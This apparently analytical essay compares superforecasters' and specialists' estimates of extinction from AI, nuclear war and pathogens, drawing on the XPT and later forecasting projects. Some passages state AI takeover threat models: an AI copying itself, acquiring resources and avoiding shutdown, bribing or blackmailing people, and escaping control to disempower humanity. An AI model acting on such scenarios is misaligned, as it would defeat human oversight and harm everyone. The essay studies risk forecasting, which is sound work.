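Some participants also mentioned the Industrial Revolution. The world economy grew by a small fraction of a percent a year for most of history and has since grown at around 3%, so anyone in 1700 who assumed past growth would continue would have been badly wrong. Nuclear weapons broke a trend too. Almost nobody a century ago would have considered them a plausible threat to humanity's existence. But people remember inventions like these and forget the many that changed little, so a few famous examples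 don't show how often new technologies break long trends.

The base rate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Each figure in this table is a rough calculation from a real record, and all but the mammals' come from Laplace's rule. Under that rule, the chance of an event in the next trial is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after k events in n trials, and the chance of at least one event in the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1) after n years without any.

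| Past cases | Record | Chance of extinction this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | Up to 1.8 extinctions per million species each year | 0.01% by 2100 |
| Years since *Homo sapiens* appeared | No extinction in 300,000 years | 0.03% by 2100 |
| Years since AI research began in 1956 | No extinction in the 66 years to 2022 | 54% by 2100 |
| Other human species that lived at the same time as ours | At least four, all now extinct | 83%, with no date |

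The 54% is not credible. It is so high because 66 years is a short record and because the rule starts from the assumption that a yearly risk near 90% is as plausible as one near 1%. The 83% has different problems, since the other human species disappeared over tens of thousands of years and did not design or train the humans who replaced them. Still, giving this comparison a weight of just 1% would put the risk at 0.83%, more than twice the superforecasters' median, even if everything else added nothing. One concerned participant concluded that this kind of conflict should at least cast doubt on very confident starting points.

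Sceptics can reply that someone can find a frightening comparison for almost anything new. If each comparison deserves a weight of 1%, forecasters would have to see a meaningful risk of disaster in almost every new technology. I think this reply is right, so forecasters need reasons for the weights they choose.

### Can anything settle the choice?

Forecasters can make a comparison more reliable by counting every relevant case, including the ones that don't fit. People have wiped out many species, but cockroaches, raccoons and ants are doing well, and chimpanzees survive, although people control what happens to them. During the 2023 project, one concerned participant lowered their estimate of the risk from AI after learning more about how often other species died out after the rise of humans. The species comparison may be better evidence that humans could lose control than that they could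 go extinct.

Forecasters can also check which comparisons work well on questions that resolve sooner. AI's history of hype suggested that progress would be slow, and the superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores even more than the experts did. But no such question can test the species comparison in the same way, because no AI has yet been far more capable than people at everything.

Forecasters also have to argue about how AI works and how people will respond to it. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups accepted the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something much smarter than they are.

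The groups also disagreed about what has to happen for humanity to survive. If there are five safeguards, such as careful training and effective regulation, and each has an independent 30% chance of failing, the risk of extinction is 0.24% when all five must fail and 83% when one failure is enough. The sceptics usually reasoned as if all the safeguards had to fail, while the concerned group usually reasoned as if one failure was enough. Two people could therefore agree on every safeguard's chance of failing and still give extinction risks that differ by a factor of hundreds.

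A call between two participants, named Blake and Wesley by Rosenberg and colleagues, shows how this affected their estimates. Blake, a sceptic, thought that current safeguards looked insufficient and didn't know whether anyone would invent better ones in time, but put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley couldn't see how these views fitted together. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a huge number of outcomes that nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why people would be fine in nearly all of them.

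That question is hard for Blake to answer if AI has already escaped human control, because the world would then have no particular tendency to stay safe for people. Blake's approach makes more sense while people can still notice and correct problems. Much of the past stability that superforecasters rely on came from people reacting to danger, so it is a good guide only while they can still react.

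### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

Many forecasters with low estimates also argued that killing nearly everyone is extremely difficult. To bring a population of eight billion below 5,000, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million. Epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, according to one estimate in *Extinction of the human species*. A disaster that killed 90% of people worldwide would still leave 800 million alive.

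Participants gave examples of people who might survive. About two million people live in the Sahara, and one XPT team thought there were around ten thousand people in tribes that avoid outside contact. In the 2023 project, a sceptic mentioned Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 people in northern Canada reachable only by air or sea. Another pointed out that about three quarters of the people in Papua New Guinea, more than seven million, live in rural areas and largely support themselves.

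One participant added that an AI strong enough to kill everyone would have little to fear from people, and so little reason to kill them. A weaker AI would have more reason but would be more likely to fail. This is a good argument against deliberate extermination by an AI that sees people as a threat, but it doesn't apply to an AI that kills people as a side effect of pursuing something else. One XPT team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would kill everyone, including people in remote villages.

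A concerned participant asked the sceptics whether they would change their minds if an AI could kill everyone with less than 0.1% of its resources, and one of them agreed that this would matter. Whether 0.1% would be enough depends heavily on economic growth. After 30 years of 15% growth, the world economy would be 66 times its present size, and 0.1% of it would be about 7% of today's economy. The concerned participant thought that wouldn't be enough to cause extinction without some radical new technology. After 30 years of 30% growth, 0.1% of the economy would be 2.6 times the size of today's economy, which the participant thought was fairly likely to be enough. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy should therefore be less reassured by the remoteness of places like Iqaluit.

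The difficulty of killing everyone explains only a modest part of the disagreement, because the groups already disagreed widely about the probability of mass death. On a logarithmic scale, the step from mass death to extinction accounts for about a sixth of the gap between the groups' extinction estimates in the XPT. In the 2023 project, the step from mass death to existential catastrophe accounts for about a third of the gap. Both shares are rough, because they come from medians and because this step also depends on whether an AI would aim to kill everyone.

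### What recent progress does to the hype argument

By 2026, superforecasters had become much less inclined to see AI as another overhyped technology. In LEAP's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much impact AI would have by 2040. The most common view among superforecasters, held by 38%, was that AI would most likely be a technology of the decade, like credit cards. By the eighth wave, nine months later, the most common view, held by 43%, was that it would most likely be a technology of the century, like electricity. Still, about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of impact of their first forecast.

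The superforecasters also took more extreme possibilities seriously, giving on average a 23% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture and an 8.5% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The concerned group began with a comparison close to the latter. If an impact comparable to the rise of humans carried even a 5% risk of extinction, it would add 0.4 percentage points to the total risk, more than the XPT superforecasters' entire estimate for the century. However, the scale measures how much AI changes the world, and an enormous impact could be good.

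AI's progress has weakened the argument that AI always disappoints, but not the argument that predictions of doom usually fail. Humanity's survival since 2022, as AI has become much more capable, isn't good evidence for the sceptics either, because both groups were almost certain that humanity would still be here in 2026. Even the XPT's AI experts gave only a 0.02% chance of extinction by 2030.

A rough calculation suggests that expecting slow progress may have lowered the XPT superforecasters' estimate by a factor of about 2.7. In the XPT's exit survey, they gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if it did. LEAP's superforecasters have given answers that imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 and 80% by 2100, so they might give about 60% for 2070. With the same 1% risk, the chance of extinction would be 0.6%, compared with the 0.225% that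 the XPT's superforecasters gave for AI in the exit survey. The difference could be smaller, because the 1% covers extinction from any cause and LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work.

The same correction raises the experts' estimate, because the XPT's AI experts gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2070. They put the risk of extinction at 6% if AGI arrived, so a 60% chance of AGI implies a 3.6% risk, compared with the 2% they gave for AI in the exit survey. The experts' figure is still about six times the superforecasters'. Forecasters may not revise their estimates so mechanically. LEAP's experts expect AGI by about 2050 if it comes this century, but they put the risk of an AI catastrophe at less than half the estimate of the XPT's AI experts.

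## Would more time and debate have closed the gap?

More time and debate would probably have narrowed the gap, but not closed it. During the XPT's four months of discussion, the superforecasters' estimate fell slightly. It should have risen if they had started low because they didn't know the arguments. In a follow-up project, people who disagreed about AI learned to state each other's arguments well but still disagreed. The best evidence that more study makes a difference comes from superforecasters whom a foundation paid to review Carlsmith's report. They gave higher estimates than the XPT's superforecasters, though still well below Carlsmith's.

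Superforecasters may have given AI too little attention to see why it might be dangerous, and experts may have spent so long among people who agree with them that they never heard the best objections. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants were new to the argument that AI could cause extinction, and that a few months of discussing it alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb it. One of Alexander's readers replied that a ten-year-old can follow the story of an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips, so perhaps the superforecasters understood the argument and found it implausible.

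### How the forecasts moved

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | First stage | End of the XPT |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts' median | 6% | 3% |
| Point gap | 5.5 | 2.62 |
| Ratio gap | 12 | 7.9 |

During the tournament, the gap between the two groups' forecasts halved in percentage points, but the ratio between them fell by only a third. On a logarithmic scale, the gap narrowed by about a sixth.

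All of that narrowing came from the experts lowering their estimates. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which moved them further from the experts' view. If each median had fallen by the same percentage again in every further tournament, the two would have met after about five more, at roughly 0.1%, below where either group started. Nobody should take that projection literally, but the superforecasters clearly weren't moving toward the experts. The drop in the experts' median is consistent with their not having heard good objections before, though some may also have wanted to avoid sounding alarmist.

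### What participants remember of the debate

Participants' accounts suggest that the XPT was a poor test of what debate can do. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the first round of persuasion was moderately productive, but that the rest dragged on for nearly three months even though most of the benefit had come in the first couple of weeks. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15. At around 50 hours of work in total, someone who kept to 15 questions had little more than three hours for each. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

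McCluskey also admitted to being a poor advocate. He hadn't prepared an answer for people who thought recent progress in AI was hype. Rosenberg and colleagues quote him as saying that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had almost forgotten intelligent people could think this.

Other participants said there was little discussion. One said that barely any arguing happened in their group, and another that only about a third of their group joined in. Another participant waited more than a week for feedback on forecasts and had forgotten the details by the time it came. When the organisers brought experts and superforecasters together, people had been taking part for months and no longer had to post a minimum number of comments. Damien Laird, who also took part, doubted that comment threads were adequate and wanted to set up calls to examine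 people's assumptions.

A participant who was sceptical about AI risk thought most of the people worried about it had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their arguments.

These are a few people's memories, and people who found a tournament frustrating may be more likely to write about it. But both sides made similar complaints. The complaints make the lack of convergence much less surprising, but they don't show whether a better debate would have closed the gap.

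### A second attempt with better conditions

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project was partly a response to such complaints. For eight weeks in April and May, the institute paid 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts by the hour to work on a single subject. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Individual totals ranged from 25 to 100 hours.

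The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Most of them also attended question sessions with AI risk specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when written discussions turned hostile.

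Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to test four possible explanations for the disagreement: that the groups had not engaged with each other's arguments, that they expected different things from AI by 2030, that they expected different things from it in the longer run, and that they disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

More time and debate didn't produce much more agreement. The sceptics' median for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 7% on a logarithmic scale. Even this overstates the effect of the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

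Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups produced very similar lists. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics distrusted theories without real-life examples. Sceptics knew that the concerned group thought commercial pressure would make AI companies careless. Blake, the sceptic who had the call with Wesley, wrote part of the concerned group's case in that group's voice, including a complaint about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

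People can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, so this doesn't prove that the groups fully understood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues call it moderate evidence against the first explanation, which seems fair.

### Could any discovery by 2030 settle it?

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the institute came up with about 250 questions and made forecasts on the most promising. The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

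Rosenberg and colleagues ranked all 121 possible pairs by how much this question would help. They illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle, Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the tests find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

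Blake gave a 15% chance that the tests would find these abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. Combining their odds gives about 22%. The expected difference once they learn the answer is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the institute's own logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%.

The pair would move closer only if the tests found nothing, because Yael would then worry less. Finding the abilities would push them further apart. The median sceptic would react more strongly to that result than Blake, raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but gave only a 1% chance that the tests would find the abilities.

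If the sceptics were consistent, they could not have expected any crux to raise their estimates much. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, since anyone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%. The lack of a strong crux is partly due to the sceptics' low starting estimates, and doesn't prove that they would ignore evidence.

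Some discoveries would widen the disagreement. The institute asked what would happen if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate would be 6% if that happened and 32% if it didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Participants seem to have assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would have a good reason for changing their minds, and probably weren't planning just to copy them.

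People on the same side also interpret the same event in opposite ways. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year by 2070, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. The concerned group split six to five in favour of lowering it. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close.

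More thinking time did change some answers. Concerned participants spent about ten minutes estimating the risk of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, and their median was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a fuller version of the question, their median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any such disaster. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. These forecasts were too unstable to show whether more study would raise or lower the main estimate.

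### Do the groups disagree mainly about when?

Since expectations for 2030 explained so little of the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues looked at longer-term forecasts. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, defined as AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm within 1,000 years were also close, at 40% and 30%. Severe harm could mean a large fall in wellbeing as well as mass death. The groups differed much more about when the harm would happen.

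| Median chance of severe harm from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The table shows separately how asking about a broader range of harms and a longer period brought the groups' answers closer together. Broadening the harm from existential catastrophe while keeping the date at 2100 widens the difference from about 20 percentage points to 27 but cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6. Extending the period to 1,000 years then reduces the difference to 10 points and the ratio to 1.3. Only the longer period narrows the difference in points, but the broader harm accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the ratio on a logarithmic scale.

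The disagreement is only partly about timing, because the two groups may never have come close to agreeing about extinction. The sceptics' medians for three kinds of extinction by 2100 add up to only about 0.06%. They gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would cause the large fall in wellbeing, twice the concerned group's figure. Much of the sceptics' 30% may therefore be for futures in which many people are alive but miserable.

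The groups disagreed most about whether AI would cause extinction without anyone directing it to kill. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would cause extinction intentionally by 2100, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction as an unintended effect of AI's actions, the figures were 3% and 0.01%. The gap was much smaller for extinction through human misuse of AI, where the figures were 0.5% and 0.03%.

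The sceptics expected centuries to pass between powerful AI and AI that dominates the world, partly because they thought a few important tasks would keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put that chance at 4%. Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people, and that AI able to do research would quickly produce better AI.

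### Different ideas of good evidence

Some of the disagreement would probably exist without AI. The concerned group was willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps even when nothing similar had happened before, while the sceptics had seen many such arguments fail. Gus, a sceptic, had discussed enough thought experiments at college to be very suspicious of them, and doubted that the groups would ever settle the matter. Wesley thought the basic case was simple: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control its goals.

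Neither habit is unreasonable, and eight weeks of discussion gave people little new evidence about which one works better for AI. A disagreement about how to weigh evidence is also hard to resolve by exchanging arguments, because each side judges them by its own standards. Temperament may matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, and suggests that they may be more conscientious. With only 22 people, this is weak evidence.

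### How much can 22 people show?

The project's design made agreement unlikely. The institute chose sceptics who had forecast less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI in the XPT, which excluded any superforecaster whom the first debate had persuaded to go above that. It chose concerned participants partly because others had recommended them as clear advocates for that side's views. People who are good at defending a position may be less willing than most to give it up. Typical experts and superforecasters might have changed their forecasts more under the same conditions.

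Participants also spent little time on the project compared with a research career. A full-time researcher works about 2,000 hours a year, while the sceptics spent 80 hours, or two working weeks, and the concerned group spent 31 hours, less than one week. The concerned group's shorter time makes the project a weaker test of whether experts would change their minds after a long encounter with good critics. The project does show that clearing up misunderstandings isn't enough to close the gap, but it can't show what superforecasters would think after several years of studying AI. Those who chose to spend years on it would no longer be typical superforecasters.

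### Superforecasters who studied one argument closely

A less selective test took place at about the same time. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, to review Carlsmith's report and forecast when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The reviewers, some of whom had expertise in AI, first worked alone. They then challenged one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. The reviewers made their final forecasts in May 2023.

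These are their final medians for the six steps of Carlsmith's argument, next to his own figures.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and acts | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
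| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. For the last three steps, the products are 0.5% for them and 25% for him, which is about 50 times as high. Like the sceptics in the 2023 project, the superforecasters expected powerful AI but doubted that it would defeat humanity.

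Part of that fiftyfold difference is about values. Carlsmith noted that the last step, whether permanent rule by AI would be an existential catastrophe, is largely a philosophical question. Without that step, the difference is still about twentyfold, and nearly all of it is about whether people would contain the damage.

Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. Medians for separate steps don't have to multiply to the overall median, but a difference this large is a reason not to rely too heavily on either number.

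The reviewers were more worried than the XPT's superforecasters. They put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 1%, higher than the XPT's 0.38% for extinction by 2100, even though their forecast covered 30 fewer years. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, compared with 13% in the XPT's exit survey. They estimated a 6% chance that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

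Careful study may have caused the increase, but other factors could also explain it. The reviewers were forecasting existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and they made their final forecasts after the release of GPT-4, when many people were revising their expectations. If study caused the whole increase, raising the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% to 1% would close nearly half of the gap with the AI experts on a logarithmic scale, and the experts' 3% would still be three times as high.

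Carlsmith didn't change his mind much either. Few arguments in the reviews persuaded him, though the low estimates made him somewhat less confident in his own view. He also thought that successful forecasters might be best at judging how much weight each consideration deserves, which is harder to argue about than the considerations are. If so, superforecasters could be right about AI and still be unable to persuade an expert, however long they talked.

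## Does the same gap appear for nuclear, biological and climate risk?

The gap does appear for nuclear and biological risk, so much of the disagreement about extinction from AI probably has causes that aren't specific to AI. In the XPT, nuclear specialists' estimate of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 was about seven times the superforecasters', nearly the same ratio as for AI. For extinction from engineered pathogens, the ratio was 100. For catastrophe, the gap was wider for AI than for nuclear weapons, with ratios of 5.6 and 2. The organisers didn't ask about extinction from climate change because climate experts told them the risk was extremely low.

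Comparing the gap across these risks can help identify its cause, because AI experts and nuclear specialists know different things but may have joined their fields for similar reasons. If specialists in every field give higher estimates than superforecasters by a similar factor, the cause is probably general. For example, worried people may be more likely to specialise in any danger, or superforecasters may give low probabilities to any great upheaval. If the factor is much larger for AI, something about AI must be adding to the gap.

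| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk | Ratio gap | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.62 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.48 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 0.99 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 | 4 |
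| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 | 2.2 |

In percentage points, the gap is largest for AI for both extinction and catastrophe. This is mainly because both groups thought AI was the most likely of the three to cause extinction, and the specialists also thought it was the most likely to cause a catastrophe.

The biological figures are much less reliable than the others. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers worried about participants producing dangerous information, so they asked about biological catastrophe and extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons or debate. Only seven biological specialists answered the final survey, so their median is one person's answer. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about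 tenfold and the specialists' rose slightly, so the ratio between the two groups' estimates was much smaller at the start. The true ratio could be well below 100 and still be as large as the one for AI.

The ban on discussing dangerous information may have kept the two groups' forecasts apart. One biology specialist who took part couldn't persuade the superforecasters that synthetic biology had created new ways to kill many people, partly because of this ban. If specialists know things about pathogens that they can't safely share, superforecasters will underestimate the risk however carefully they think.

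### From catastrophe to extinction

The ratios for AI and nuclear extinction are almost equal, but they arise differently. Dividing extinction medians by catastrophe medians, as before, shows roughly how each ratio arises for all three risks.

| Chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9% | 6.9% | 3.7 |
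| Engineered pathogens | 1.3% | 33% | 27 |

On nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, experts and superforecasters disagreed more about how likely a catastrophe would be to cause extinction than about how likely the catastrophe was, while on AI the reverse was true. Measured on a logarithmic scale, disagreement about whether a catastrophe would cause extinction accounts for about two thirds of the gap between their extinction forecasts for nuclear weapons and 70% for engineered pathogens, but only about a sixth for AI.

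For nuclear weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the gap comes from disagreement about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would cause one. Nobody has been able to test the models of nuclear winter, and their results depend on assumptions about how many weapons explode, where, and in what season. One team noted that most of the research seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control. The team couldn't tell whether the frightening models had led to the campaigning or the other way round, and the same uncertainty applies to AI experts' worry.

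Forecasters who doubted that nuclear war could kill everyone pointed out that most targets would be in the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands.

The gap on biological risk is harder to trace to a particular disagreement, because the two groups' forecasts of smaller events were fairly close and neither group's were always higher.

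| Median number of events expected by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biological specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes from a laboratory that kill at least 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Bioweapon attacks that kill at least 1,000 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Bioweapon attacks that kill at least 100,000 | 0.19 | 0 |

The figures for attacks add the medians for states and for other attackers. The superforecasters expected more of the deadliest attacks than the specialists did, yet thought extinction a hundred times less likely. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their estimates of extinction with their estimates of the events that might lead to it. Or the specialists may have been thinking of other causes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They may also have expected most of the danger after 2050. A few specialists may have been very worried about the largest attacks even though the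 group's median was zero.

### Superforecasters also departed from base rates

Superforecasters moved further from the historical record on natural epidemics than biological specialists did. We would expect the opposite if their low estimates came from relying too heavily on base rates. XPT teams most often put the historical chance of an epidemic that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which adds up to between 20% and 24% by 2100. The specialists' median forecast was 8.14%, and the superforecasters' was 3.63%. Both groups thought the world had become safer, and teams most often credited modern medicine and other technology.

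The result is similar for nuclear weapons. By 2022 there had been 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 78 ÷ (77 + 78 + 1), or 50%, of at least one by 2100. The specialists said 8% and the superforecasters 4%. Such a short record is a poor guide, and participants disagreed about how to use it. Most said the base rate of nuclear catastrophe was zero, since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted the bombings as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, and some excluded them because they happened during a world war. One team found that these choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

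Superforecasters may therefore share a confidence that people will keep disasters under control, rather than a habit of assuming the future will resemble the past. That confidence would also lower their estimates for AI, and would be much harder than the habit to correct with a better base rate.

### Do specialists exaggerate the danger in their own field?

Experts are often accused of exaggerating the risks they study. The nuclear questions test this directly, because specialists in other fields answered them too.

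| Nuclear risk by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear specialists | 8% | 0.55% |
| Specialists in other fields | 8% | 0.19% |
| Generalists who study existential risk | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Members of the public | 10% | 2% |

Nuclear specialists' estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was twice the superforecasters', but specialists in AI, biology and climate gave the same estimate. Knowledge of nuclear weapons is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. The other specialists weren't only deferring to the nuclear specialists on their teams, because they gave a higher estimate for 2030, 1.4% compared with 1%. Some deference is still possible, since the biology specialist who failed to persuade the superforecasters recalled simply going along with everyone else on AI.

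AI experts probably made up more than half of the specialists in other fields, because the XPT recruited far more of them than any other kind of expert. They seem to have been more worried than superforecasters about nuclear war as well as AI. Their technical knowledge of AI probably doesn't explain why they were more worried about both.

For extinction, there is some sign that specialists give higher estimates for risks in their own field. The nuclear specialists' estimate was nearly three times that of specialists in other fields, which was about two and a half times the superforecasters'. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between nuclear specialists and other specialists makes up roughly half of the gap between nuclear specialists and superforecasters. That difference might reflect exaggeration, knowledge or, with only 13 nuclear specialists, chance.

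Climate is the clearest exception to the complaint that experts exaggerate the danger of their own subject. In pilot interviews, climate experts told the organisers that they would put an extremely low probability on extinction from climate change. They also thought the damage would come too slowly, and often too indirectly, to kill a tenth of humanity within five years. On their advice, the organisers left out both questions. The organisers never asked superforecasters for a climate estimate, so we can't tell whether the gap would have disappeared. Leaving out the questions is also weak evidence of how much harm climate change might do over a century, since slow damage could still be enormous.

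Biological specialists were sometimes less worried than superforecasters too. They gave a 0.85% chance of a catastrophe from natural pathogens by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 1%, and they expected fewer deadly laboratory escapes. But they gave a higher probability of extinction from natural pathogens, at 0.01% compared with 0.0018%.

The organisers recruited their specialists partly through existential risk organisations and a forum for effective altruists, which can explain a gap across all the risks better than exaggeration can. In a discussion of the biological results, the institute told a reader that its specialists were probably more worried than people at an ordinary conference on global health security. According to Williams, eight of the 14 people classed as biological specialists were graduate students. If the same recruiting drew worried people from every field, it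 would raise all the specialists' estimates even if none of them favoured their own subject.

### A larger nuclear study, and one on AI and biology

A later study, published in October 2024, suggests that the nuclear gap wasn't due to a small sample of 13 people. The 110 nuclear specialists surveyed gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the 41 superforecasters gave 1%. Both groups also judged how particular events and policies would change the risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, after so many experts had dropped out of the XPT, the institute surveyed nuclear specialists instead of asking them to debate online for four months.

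The ratio of five is larger than the ratio of about two for nuclear catastrophe in the XPT. A straight line between the XPT medians for 2030 and 2050 puts the risk by 2045 of a nuclear disaster that kills more than 800 million people at about 1.5% among superforecasters and 2.8% among nuclear specialists. A war that kills 10 million should be considerably more likely. The specialists' estimate was higher in the later study, but the superforecasters' was lower, which is puzzling. The later study had different participants and covered about two fewer years, which may account for some of this. Superforecasters' estimates of rare disasters may also depend less on the size of the disaster than they should.

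Superforecasters and specialists have disagreed less about AI's effect on biological risk. The institute's chief executive, citing a study of the subject, wrote that the two groups had been relatively aligned so far on this and on cyberattacks that use AI. So the groups don't disagree sharply about every risk that involves AI. They might agree about how much AI helps an attacker and still disagree, as they did in the XPT, about whether an attack could kill everyone.

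### Why people who fear one disaster fear the others

XPT participants who feared one risk tended to fear the others. This could reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, or a habit with numbers, such as writing 1% for anything that seems unlikely.

A belief in fragility fits some of what participants wrote. One team noted that members with higher nuclear forecasts gave more weight to the Cold War's near misses and to leaders' bad behaviour during them. Karger suspects that people who worry about AI are more likely to think the world came close to nuclear catastrophe in those years, and would like to ask them. Other participants were optimistic about risks in general. One found it tedious to reword the same scepticism for each question. Another remembered a teammate who thought extinction impossible unless God decided to end the world, which would put that teammate's estimates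 for AI, nuclear war and disease all close to zero.

The way people choose numbers fits other results better. The public's median estimate was 2% for both extinction from nuclear weapons and extinction from AI, perhaps because 2% is the number people give for any remote disaster. The ratio of specialists' estimates to superforecasters' also tends to grow as the event becomes less likely. For nuclear weapons by 2030, it was 1.1 for a single use that kills more than 1,000 people (though only four specialists answered), 2 for catastrophe and 20 for extinction. Specialists would produce this pattern if they were reluctant to write very small numbers, but also if they thought civilisation recovers badly from shocks.

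Neither reading easily explains why the groups' medians for extinction from natural causes were almost identical. A fragile civilisation should be more likely to die out after an asteroid strike, and someone who avoids tiny numbers should avoid them for asteroids too. Perhaps many participants looked up the base rate, but they can't all have done so, because their estimates varied too widely. Even after leaving out answers of zero, an estimate near the top of the range was about 66,000 times one near the bottom, compared with about 6,000 times for nuclear extinction.

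The catastrophe estimates favour the explanation that specialists believe the world is more fragile than superforecasters do. Specialists in every field gave nuclear catastrophe about twice the probability that superforecasters did, roughly 8% against 4%, and these numbers are large enough that trouble with tiny probabilities is unlikely to explain the gap. The median estimates for extinction are well below 1%, so the way people handle very small numbers could be adding to the difference there.

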